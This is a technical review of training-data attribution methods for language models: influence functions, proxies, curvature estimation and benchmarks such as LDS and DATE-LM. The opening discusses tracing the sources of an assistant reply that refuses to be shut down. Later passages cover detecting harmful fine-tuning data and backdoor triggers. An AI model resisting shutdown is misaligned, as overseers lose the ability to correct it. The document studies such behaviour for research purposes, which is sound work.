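The best-known finding is that influential texts became more abstract as the models grew. For the reply in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the smallest model's top sequences included a history of the Anglican church in America and a news report about a coalition government. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were mostly unrelated to it. The largest model's top sequences included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and a story about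 a man close to death in a desert. Size mattered less for simple facts. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top sequences at both sizes mentioned the Consumer Price Index.

This pattern could mean that larger models generalise more abstractly, but it could also partly come from the method. The assistant that wrote many of the replies was larger than all four models under study. An 810-million-parameter model would probably assign those replies very low probability, so its gradients might mostly reflect a few unlikely phrases.

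The sizes of the scores are another reason for caution. One query was a joke reply naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister. The influential sequence shown for the largest model scored 0.096, which predicts that one more copy in the training data would raise the reply's probability by about 10%. The one for the smallest model scored 2.570, which predicts a 13-fold increase. A first-order estimate is unlikely to be reliable for such a large change. Nobody in this study retrained a model without the influential texts, so the trend towards abstraction in the scores is only suggestive evidence about the models.

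### Harmful examples in a fine-tuning set

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a mostly negative answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with low-rank adapters, then tested whether influence scores could find training examples that should matter for a given output.

In one test, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of benign ones. Even the most diluted mixture made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. They then scored the training data for harmful replies and counted how often the top-ranked example was harmful. They compared a simple search for similar internal activations with three influence methods, including DataInf, an approximation for models with low-rank adapters. The table gives the percentages for Llama-2-7B.

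| Harmful share of data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

Picking an example at random would have scored 8%, slightly better than any of the influence methods. On Mistral-7B, they scored 10% to 21%, somewhat better than chance. The methods also did poorly at matching emotions, grammatical transformations and backdoor triggers with training examples of the same kind, but were nearly perfect on arithmetic problems.

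These tests assume that examples of the same kind as the query influence it most. Leave-one-out retraining might not show this, because twenty harmful examples that teach the model much the same thing are partly redundant, and removing one of them may change little. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the data selected by activation similarity produced better models, so the labels alone don't explain why the influence methods failed there.

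One of the three proposed causes is that the damped inverse Hessian of a large model is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so multiplying by it hardly changes the ranking. The supporting theorem is that if the Hessian H has low rank, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ².

Low rank alone does not justify replacing the damped inverse with I/λ. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 10 in one direction and zero in the other 999, and λ = 0.1. The damped inverse multiplies a gradient by 10 in the flat directions and by about 0.1 in the curved one. A picture of this matrix would look almost exactly like a multiple of the identity. But under the Gauss-Newton Hessian with cross-entropy loss, training gradients lie entirely in the curved direction, so using I/λ would make their scores about a hundred times too large. The theorem's error estimate here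 is 10/0.1² = 1,000, far larger than the multiplier of 10 it is supposed to justify.

The approximation is good when λ is much larger than all the curvatures. Heavy damping could explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product gave such similar results, but that would be a problem with the settings rather than an unavoidable result of model size. The paper illustrates the theorem with simulated random matrices, not the curvature of a language model.

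The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. As fine-tuning went on, the influence methods' accuracy stayed low and unstable, while activation similarity kept working well. This fits the earlier evidence that scores depend on the checkpoint, although it doesn't show that lack of convergence caused the errors.

The third objection is that changes in the parameters do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, whether the data was benign or harmful. Its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points after the benign data and by 90.71 after the harmful data. However, an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) affects the measurement and a shift of (0, 0.13) does not, although both have the same length.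 The 90-point jump does suggest that a linear prediction would be poor, which is a separate objection.

Later results are mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reported in 2025 that standard influence functions failed similarly on Llama-2-7B. But *Under the Influence* found that in small pretrained models the highest-scoring texts were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the property under test. Retraining experiments with EK-FAC have also identified groups of sentences that influence a small language model. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and the small-model studies did not repeat their fine-tuning tests. The earlier negative result therefore applies most clearly to the methods Li and colleagues used on adapter-tuned models.

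### Using a small model as a proxy

A small proxy model can score data in place of a large one, but it has to respond to changes in the training data in much the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether small models do this by training language models of different sizes on the same ten data distributions. Six came from single sources, such as books or Wikipedia, and four came from data-selection methods. The largest models had 760 million parameters, and the smallest had about 40 million and took 370 times less compute to train.

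The researchers then checked whether training data that gave a small proxy model a low loss on a test set also gave the large model a low loss. Agreement was high on all six test sets for a proxy that they describe as having 57 million parameters and using 175 times less compute, although their appendix gives these figures as 82 million and 85 times. The 40-million-parameter proxy agreed well on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. A proxy could be informative even about a task on which its accuracy was no better than guessing, because its loss still changed with the training data.

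This is encouraging for choosing between data sources, but each correlation is based on only ten distributions, so a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. Training on Wikipedia instead of computer code is also a much larger change than removing one article. Agreement on individual test questions was weaker for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

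Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution itself, using TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, they computed scores with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest model and measured how well the scores predicted that model's outputs when it was trained on random subsets of the data. The LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller. Using a smaller proxy on ImageNet therefore lost little accuracy, but even an LDS of 0.21 indicates weak predictions.

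Agreement between two models doesn't show that an influence estimate is accurate for either, so a good proxy model is useful for attribution only if the estimate is also accurate on the proxy. Suppose a small and a large model's outputs have a correlation of 0.9 across different training sets, and an influence method's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the small model's outputs. The predictions' correlation with the large model's outputs could then be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. If the method had a correlation of 0.9 with the small model, the range would be 0.62 to 1.

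Small proxy models worked less well for selecting language-model data than for comparing data sources. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, every proxy beat random selection. But performance began to drop once the large model used four times as much compute as the proxy, a much smaller ratio than 175.

### Compressing the target model

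A ready-made small model used as a proxy may have learned from different data than the target model, or in a different way. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead build their proxy, IProX, by compressing the target model, in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*.

Ordinary compression keeps the largest components of each weight matrix, which may not be the ones that matter most for gradients. Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 0.5, each with its own output, and their typical inputs are 0.1 and 10. The outputs are then 0.3 and 5. Ordinary compression to a single component would keep the 3, but IProX would keep the 0.5 if the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs.

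If a layer has inputs h and the loss has derivatives δ with respect to the layer's outputs, changing the layer's weights by E changes the loss on an example by about δᵀEh. IProX compresses the weights so that the average of (δᵀEh)² stays small, then trains the compressed model to match the target model's gradients within the compressed layers and to give similar outputs.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used TracIn with each proxy to score a set of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the full target model on the top-scoring 5%. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average result on three benchmarks. The smallest IProX models had 1.3 to 3.3 billion parameters, and the largest had 2.5 to 5.8 billion.

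| Model that chose the data | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3-4B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 49.05 | 45.16 | 64.69 | 61.22 |
| Ready-made small model | 47.35 | 44.12 | 63.81 | 59.06 |
| Smallest IProX | 47.54 | 45.65 | 64.18 | 60.43 |
| Largest IProX | 48.97 | 47.06 | 65.32 | 61.62 |

IProX chose better data than the ready-made model in every case, although the gain was only 0.19 for the smallest Llama proxy. For Qwen 3-4B, even an IProX proxy smaller than the ready-made model chose better data. On Llama, scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including the time to build the proxy.

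For three of the four targets, data selected with the largest proxy gave better results than data selected with the target itself. This is good for data selection, but it shows that the test does not measure how closely a proxy reproduces the target's scores, because a perfect copy of those scores would select the same data and match the target's result, apart from chance variation. The researchers also compared the scores directly on a four-layer network with synthetic data. IProX's compression preserved the influence ranking much better than ordinary compression did in that comparison. However, even a perfect match would only reproduce TracIn's scores, which may or may not predict the effects of retraining.

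### Unfamiliar queries

Theory predicts larger errors in influence estimates for unfamiliar queries. Suppose we train a model mainly on news articles, then ask it about its own goals. Few training examples constrain its answer, so the query's gradient is likely to have large components in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. Curvature errors distort influence scores most in those directions.

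Predicting the effect of removing training data requires the curvature of the training loss, even when the query comes from a different source from the training data. TrackStar mixes the queries into this curvature term, which changes what the score estimates.

Proxies are also less reliable for queries that differ from the training data. The error bound for IProX loosens as that difference grows. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be why IProX helped more on open-ended questions, which resembled the training data, than on multiple-choice exams. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in format and difficulty.

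*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* tested Pythia-2.8B on an assistant query about an AI's objective function, taken from the 2023 scale study. Both EK-FAC and the covariance method performed poorly. Token overlap explained much of the influence, and repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results. But the candidates were only 400 training sequences, which may not have included any useful ones, so the unfamiliar query may not fully explain the poor results.

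### Estimating curvature from a sample

For a large corpus, researchers often estimate the curvature from a sample of the training data. This works well for common patterns but less well for rare ones. Suppose 100 documents in a million mention a certain name, and each contributes a curvature of 1 in a direction that no other document affects. The average curvature in that direction is 0.0001. A random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 37% chance of containing none of the 100, which would make the estimated curvature in that direction zero.

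With λ = 0.00001, the correct multiplier is about 9,100, but the sample without the name gives 100,000, 11 times too large. With λ = 0.01, the two multipliers are 99 and 100, so the error hardly matters. The sampled curvature is right on average, but its inverse is too large on average, because missing a rare direction increases the inverse more than oversampling that direction reduces it.

*Under the Influence* used the same sample for fitting the curvature and scoring the data. In the grammatical tests, that sample contained 5 million sentences. Every sentence it scored therefore contributed to the curvature estimate, which avoids the worst case in this example. For factual queries, the study added all the sentences containing the fact to a fixed sample of 5 million others. Relevant sentences were therefore ranked against fewer others than in the full corpus, so these results may make retrieval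 from the full corpus look easier than it is.

### Fine-tuning after pretraining

When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, the correct curvature depends on which stage the removed example came from. For a fine-tuning example, it is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, since that stage doesn't use the pretraining data. If the developer mixes some pretraining data into fine-tuning, the curvature must include the loss on that data too. Using only the pretraining curvature would assume that the parameters can barely move in a direction that mattered for the pretraining data, even if the fine-tuning data left them free to do so.

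Removing a pretraining example has an indirect effect, because it changes the point from which fine-tuning starts. Let θ₁ be the pretrained parameters and R₂ the fine-tuning loss. A simple way to represent a limited amount of fine-tuning is to let the final parameters θ₂ minimise

R₂(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ₁‖²,

where a larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the minimum, ∇R₂(θ₂) + α(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to the weight ε on a pretraining example z gives

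dθ₂/dε = −α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁),

where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses. H₁ determines how much the example moves the pretrained model, and H₂ determines how much of that movement survives fine-tuning. If H₂ has a curvature σ in some direction, the surviving fraction is α/(σ + α), which is close to 1 where the fine-tuning loss is flat.

Suppose we pretrain on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, so that θ₁ = 4, then fine-tune on the number 14 with α = 1/4, which gives θ₂ = 12. Removing the 10 from pretraining lowers θ₁ to 2 and θ₂ to 11.6, a change of −0.4 in the fine-tuned value. The two-stage formula predicts −0.3. If we treat the 10 as fine-tuning data and evaluate its gradient at 12, the predicted change is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. The pretrained value was below 10, so training on the 10 pulled it up, but the fine-tuned value is above 10, so the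 gradient for the 10 now points the other way.

Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by computing influence only on pretrained models, even when the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. Their scores concern how the pretrained model became able to produce a reply, not why the assistant preferred it to another. Reinforcement learning makes that preference even harder to explain, because the model generates its own training texts, so removing a prompt can also change the texts it learns from later.

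*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to multi-stage training. It tested accuracy by comparing EK-FAC with a slower iterative solution on a custom language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. EK-FAC scored 0.612 against that solution, or 0.523 when restricted to the MLP layers. This tests how well EK-FAC solves the equations, but the solution itself could still predict retraining poorly. The SOURCE experiment on rotated digits tested a two-stage method against retraining, but on a much smaller network.

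### Checking scores in large models

Full retraining is still practical for small language models. In one of the most thorough tests, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models of about 67 million parameters each on Wikipedia. They used normalised EK-FAC scores to find sentences that helped with each of 15 grammatical phenomena without directly containing it. They then removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models from scratch with the same initial parameters and data order.

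For every phenomenon and every model, removing the sentences selected by influence score reduced accuracy on unseen test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen for shared vocabulary reduced accuracy less, so the scores reflected more than word overlap. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on other phenomena by a median of only 0.3 points, so these sentences were not just generally useful text. But the largest drops were generally on phenomena that the original models had not learned well. The experiment removed sentences in groups, so it does not show that each sentence's score was accurate.

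Researchers could extend such a test by repeating it on models of increasing size to see whether accuracy follows a trend. If the training data grows in proportion to the parameters, a model 100 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute to train. Dai and colleagues compared several removals for each phenomenon and model, and repeating all of them at 6.7 billion parameters would take a very large amount of compute. A steady trend across small models would support a prediction about a somewhat larger one, but it would be weaker evidence about a behaviour that appears only in large models, because that behaviour can't be tested in small ones.

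Planted examples avoid most of this retraining, so they are feasible for much larger models. A developer adds texts that teach an unusual behaviour, confirms that a model trained without them lacks it, and checks whether the scores find them. But planted texts are usually more distinctive than ordinary training data, and their share of the data also matters. Li and colleagues saw accuracy on Llama fall from over 90% to under 8% as the harmful share fell from 50% to 8%, and in a pretraining corpus the planted share could be less than one in a million. For the ordinary behaviours in the 2023 scale study, influence was spread over many sequences, so there was no small set of texts to find.

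Researchers can also retrain only the last stage. *Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned a low-rank adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on 236 documents, half of them Wikipedia edits connected with advocacy and half ordinary Wikipedia text. It computed MAGIC scores, then repeated the fine-tuning, leaving out each of five subsets of the documents in turn. The scores ranked the effects of the five removals perfectly in all ten runs, each with a different document order. A random ranking of five subsets would be correct about once in 120 tries, so one perfect run is weak evidence, but ten are hard to explain by chance.

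Individual documents' scores still depended on the order of training, as expected from a method that explains a single run. With batches of four, each run also lasted only 59 steps, which gave small changes little time to grow. The pretrained weights stayed fixed, so the experiment can't test the influence of pretraining data. Restarting pretraining from a late checkpoint without one data source would test part of that influence, but would miss whatever the model had learned from that source before the checkpoint.

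## What the tests of attribution measure

One test of an attribution method is whether it correctly ranks five removals of training data. Others involve retraining on random halves of the data, deleting the top-ranked examples, looking for wrong labels, or counting how many retrieved texts state a given fact. A method can do well on one test and no better than chance on another, so a reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows what the test compared.

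### Computing the linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether summed scores predict the results of retraining. For a given query, researchers draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size and usually half of the whole. They add up the scores a(z) of the examples in each subset S:

G(S) = Σ a(z), summed over z in S.

They also train R models on each subset with different seeds and average the models' outputs to get F(S). The LDS for a query is the Spearman rank correlation between G and F across the M subsets, and papers report the average over many queries. Here a positive score must mean that including the example raises the measurement. In their tests of SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, 5 to 100 seeds per subset and up to 2,000 queries.

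Suppose a method gives four training examples A, B, C and D the scores 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. There are six ways to choose two of them to train on.

| Training subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| A and C | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
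| C and D | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 |

Without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), where M is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here M = 6 and each subset's ranks differ by one, so Σd² = 6 and the LDS is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

### Errors that the LDS does not detect

Attribution scores can have a high LDS even when the effects they predict are far too large or too small. Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the ranks, and therefore the LDS, unchanged, but it raises the predicted gap between training on A and B and training on C and D from 1.4 to 14, while the actual gap is still 1.0.

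Adding a constant to every score also leaves the LDS unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. If we subtract 2 from each score, every sum falls by 4 and the LDS is still 0.83, but all four examples now look harmful. Someone who wants to delete the harmful examples needs the zero point to be right, and the LDS doesn't test it.

The LDS also uses random subsets, while people usually want to remove examples chosen for their scores. Suppose 100 examples in a training set of 10,000 strongly support some answer. A random half contains about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5, so nearly all the retrained models were trained on between 35 and 65. Deleting all 100 leaves zero, which is ten standard deviations below the average. The scores might still predict the effect of that deletion accurately, but the LDS gives no evidence that they do.

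Random subsets also rarely leave out all the near-duplicates of a text. If a text has ten copies, a random half of the training data omits all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a method can score the copies near zero with almost no effect on its test result.

The third limit comes from adding up the scores, which, as Heidari and colleagues point out, turns methods as different as TracIn and MAGIC into additive predictors. In one setting they analyse, a model answers a question correctly only if its training data includes all k required groups. If each group is independently present in half the subsets, the best possible additive prediction explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance in the outcomes, so its correlation with them is at most 0.82 for two groups, 0.65 for three and 0.40 for five. On questions like these, a low LDS need not mean that the method estimated individual effects badly.

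### The noise ceiling

Differences between seeds lower the LDS too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance of F(S) between subsets. Averaging R runs reduces the noise variance to 1/R of its size, so the expected correlation is

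corr(G, F) / √(1 + λ/R).

A perfect predictor of the mean has corr(G, F) = 1, which makes the ceiling 1/√(1 + λ/R).

We can find λ by retraining twice on each subset. The two sets of outputs share only the variation in F(S), so their correlation is 1/(1 + λ). If that correlation is 0.25, then λ = 3, and a perfect predictor of F(S) would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the outputs from one run per subset and about 0.79 with the average of five. The ceiling for rank correlations is nearly the same. For normally distributed outputs, a correlation of r corresponds to a rank correlation of (6/π) arcsin(r/2), so 0.79 becomes 0.78.

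Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three common tests, taking the median over queries. The other columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Test | λ | Correlation between two runs | Ceiling with one run | Ceiling with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI questions, BERT | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

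The image models start from random parameters while the two language models start from pretrained ones, which probably explains much of the difference in noise. This difference in noise also makes LDS values from different tasks hard to compare. With five runs, a method whose predictions had a true correlation of 0.6 with F would score about 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on QNLI. Noise explains much less of the poor results on GPT-2, where EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 with five runs. Dividing by the ceiling raises this only to about 0.48.

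For a single query, the noise ceiling lowers every method's correlation by the same factor, so noise doesn't favour one method over another on average. With few subsets, chance can still put the methods in the wrong order.

Correcting for the noise takes less compute than adding seeds. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise variance from how much the outputs vary within each subset, then subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs. Suppose λ is 3.43 and a method has a correlation of 0.30 with the average of two runs. The averages have 1 + 3.43/2, or about 2.7, times the variance of F, so the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √2.7, or about 0.49. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20. On all three tasks, researchers could also reproduce the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models.

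Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model they come from. If c is the ratio of this noise's variance to the variance of the stable part of the predictions, averaging scores over E models gives a correlation proportional to 1/√(1 + c/E). In the earlier clothing experiment, averaging over ten runs raised the influence function's LDS from 0.30 to 0.45. The formula then gives c as about 1.6 and limits the LDS to about 0.48, however many runs are averaged. TracIn's LDS rose only from 0.20 to 0.21, so nearly all of its error was systematic.

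### Why single deletions give low scores

The noise ceiling helps explain why Bae and colleagues saw every method's LDS fall sharply for single deletions. If the standard deviation of single-deletion effects is a fiftieth of the standard deviation between seeds, λ is 2,500. A perfect predictor would then reach an LDS of about 0.09 with 20 runs per deletion and 0.20 with 100.

The *dattri* benchmark (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern across more methods. It compares three tests: correlation with single deletions, the LDS, and detection of wrong labels. The table summarises results on neural networks, and "none" means about as good as random scores.

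| Method | Single deletions | LDS | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, explicit Hessian | none | none | none |
| Influence function, LiSSA | none | better than random | better than random |
| Influence function, Arnoldi iteration | none | none | better than random |
| Gradient dot product | none | better than random | better than random |
| Gradient cosine | none | better than random | none |
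| TRAK | none | much better | much better |

All these methods did better than random on single deletions for logistic regression. In neural networks, seed noise can hide the effect of a single deletion, so a poor result in the first column alone is a weak reason to reject a method. The LDS column shows that several of the methods still partly predicted the effects of larger removals.

Researchers test whether a method detects wrong labels by changing some labels on purpose and ranking the training examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss. The reported area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. The cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so gradient cosine gives every example the same self-influence and can't rank them. That would explain why it fails this test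 but does better than random on the LDS.

Self-influence measures an example's effect on itself, so a method could find every wrong label and still be poor at tracing a particular answer to its sources. Examples with wrong labels also usually have high loss, so sorting by loss can find many of them without an attribution method.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Someone who plans to delete data can test a method more directly by deleting the examples it ranks highest and retraining. Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that models trained with five different seeds had all classified correctly. For each one, they removed the most supportive training examples, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the retrained models usually misclassified it. They tried up to six removal sizes. As a control, they removed random examples from the same class.

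SOURCE changed more predictions than the other methods, even on CIFAR-10, where another method had a higher LDS. The method that best predicted the results of training on random subsets there was therefore not the best at finding the examples that mattered most to a single prediction.

The removal test requires up to 1,800 retrained models for each attribution method, because every query and method leads to a different deletion. The LDS can reuse its retrained models for any number of queries and methods. The removal test also leaves most scores unexamined, since errors in the ranking below the deleted examples don't affect the result. Checking only whether a prediction changes is crude, because a confident prediction can lose most of its margin without changing.

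### Texts that state a fact

Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead check whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. For a factual answer, they usually check whether those texts state the fact. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, without using the language model.

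BM25 is often hard to beat. According to *Under the Influence*, Tyler Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that BM25 was better than TrackStar, their own attribution method, at retrieving texts that state a fact. *Under the Influence* also describes a study that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where texts supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

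These results are not necessarily failures, because the texts that state a fact can differ from the texts that influence a model's prediction of it. A text that states the fact may be redundant, so that removing it changes almost nothing. A text that never states the fact can still help, for example by making "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about French cities, including which one is the capital. *Under the Influence* cites work in which models recalled facts linking two entities that the researchers could not find together anywhere in the training data. That work attributes the recall to general expectations about likely answers and to related facts.

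Training the finished model for one further step on a retrieved text is a cheap way to measure influence instead. If the probability of the fact rises, the text at least pushes the model in the right direction. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the step changes the log-probability of the fact by about

−η ∇log p(fact)ᵀ ∇L(z).

The one-step test measures the effect of adding a text to a finished model. This effect is approximately proportional to the dot product of the text's gradient and the query's gradient, without the inverse Hessian. Suppose the training loss has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 in two directions and the query's gradient is (1, 1). After one step, a text with gradient (2, 0) has twice the effect of a text with gradient (0, 1). Their influence-function scores have magnitudes of 0.2 and 10, so the second text ranks far ahead. The one-step ranking may also differ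 from the ranking obtained by removing texts and retraining.

### A benchmark built around applications

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier fact-tracing tests, including the one by Chang and colleagues, reward word overlap. In their version, they replace names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that shared words are less useful for identifying those texts. Their benchmark also covers finding unsafe training data and selecting data for training.

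The safety test mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. The two safety columns show the area under the precision–recall curve, and the last column shows the share of supporting texts found in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe data | Unsafe data, with refusals | Supporting texts |
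|---|---|---|---|
| Similar activations | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.236 |

LESS is a cosine method that adjusts the gradients for the optimiser. It and the other two cosine methods outperformed the methods that keep the gradient's length. Adding refusals made every method in the table perform worse, but it hardly affected WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, whose score fell from 0.827 to 0.817.

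Refusals do influence how a model responds to harmful requests, but training on one should make an unsafe reply less likely, so an accurate signed score would rank it near the bottom. The fall in accuracy therefore probably reflects a real weakness, which is that style affects the scores more than content does. The scores were still of some use, since Jiao and colleagues made a model safer by removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining.

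The paper also reports that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines at finding supporting texts, but its results only partly support this claim. Activation similarity, one of the baselines, beat EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient dot product found 23% of the supporting texts, while BM25 found 31%.

Attribution gave little advantage in data selection. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data chosen for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three random selections gave accuracies between 59.4% and 60.9%. LESS reached 60.0% and gradient cosine 58.4%, while a weighted form of activation similarity reached 62.4%. Because the random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, a one-point difference between two methods is hard to interpret.

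### Filtering a property out of the corpus

The safety and fact tests require someone to decide which training examples count as correct answers. *Under the Influence*, by Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues, checks that decision by training models in pairs. One model learns from a full corpus, and the other learns from the same corpus with every sentence that contains the property under study removed. The researchers keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. These items provide some evidence that the full model learned the answer from the removed sentences.

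The study covers four grammatical properties:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
- reflexive pronouns that agree with their subject, as in "The boy hurt himself";
- limits on moving question words, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?";
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar.

The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. At the largest size, filtering lowered accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

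They also tested facts that relate two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, using models trained on the 5.6-billion-token corpus and on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Filtering worked less well on these facts. The Wikipedia model answered 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model answered only 3.2 percentage points fewer. The researchers count 261 facts that only the full model had learned, but the net loss was about 103, which suggests that only the filtered model had learned roughly 160 others. They explain such gains by the loss of competing answers. Without Warsaw in the corpus, for example, the model is more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

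Chance could also account for some of the changes in both directions, because the study used a single seed. The two models in each pair started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders, so the result on an item that the full model only just got right could have changed without any filtering.

For each remaining item, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the property. The best results on the largest models were as follows.

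| Property | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% |
| Question words; words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Of the three attribution methods, K-FAC performed best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar performed best on facts. Cosine similarity between gradients, which has no curvature correction, performed worst throughout.

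BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores cancels the shared words and leaves a search for "himself". Almost any sentence containing "himself" counts as a hit. BM25 does not examine the model, so its perfect score shows that a method can score well on this test by finding a property, which does not prove that it found influence. BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on facts, because the same subtraction removes the entity in the question and leaves a search for only the answer.

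The low precision of attribution methods is just as hard to interpret, because a sentence counted as a miss may still have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it might teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Most of K-FAC's apparent misses on the grammatical tests had some partial connection of this kind. For the Wikipedia facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned just one.

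For less common entities, the filter also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. The retrieval test counted those sentences as misses, even though they were part of the data whose removal made the filtered model fail. Some of them may have been influential, but finding out would require removing the apparent misses and retraining.

### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues did this for grammar in the Wikipedia study described earlier. Removing 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing matched random sentences. Their main comparisons required 250 retrained models. For each of 15 phenomena and five starting models, they separately removed influential, random and BM25-selected sentences. They also removed direct examples for the five phenomena that had enough of them.

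The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points. For the five phenomena where the additional comparison was made, removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that directly contained the phenomenon. This comparison favours the indirect evidence, because those sentences were selected by influence scores while the direct examples were sampled at random. It still shows that sentences without the phenomenon can have a large effect on accuracy.

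They also ranked the whole unfiltered corpus by influence. Direct examples were more common near the top than in the corpus as a whole, but they made up less than 19% of the top 60,000 sentences for 14 of the 15 phenomena. A test that counted only direct examples as correct would treat the rest as errors, but the retraining results show that the model had relied on many of them.

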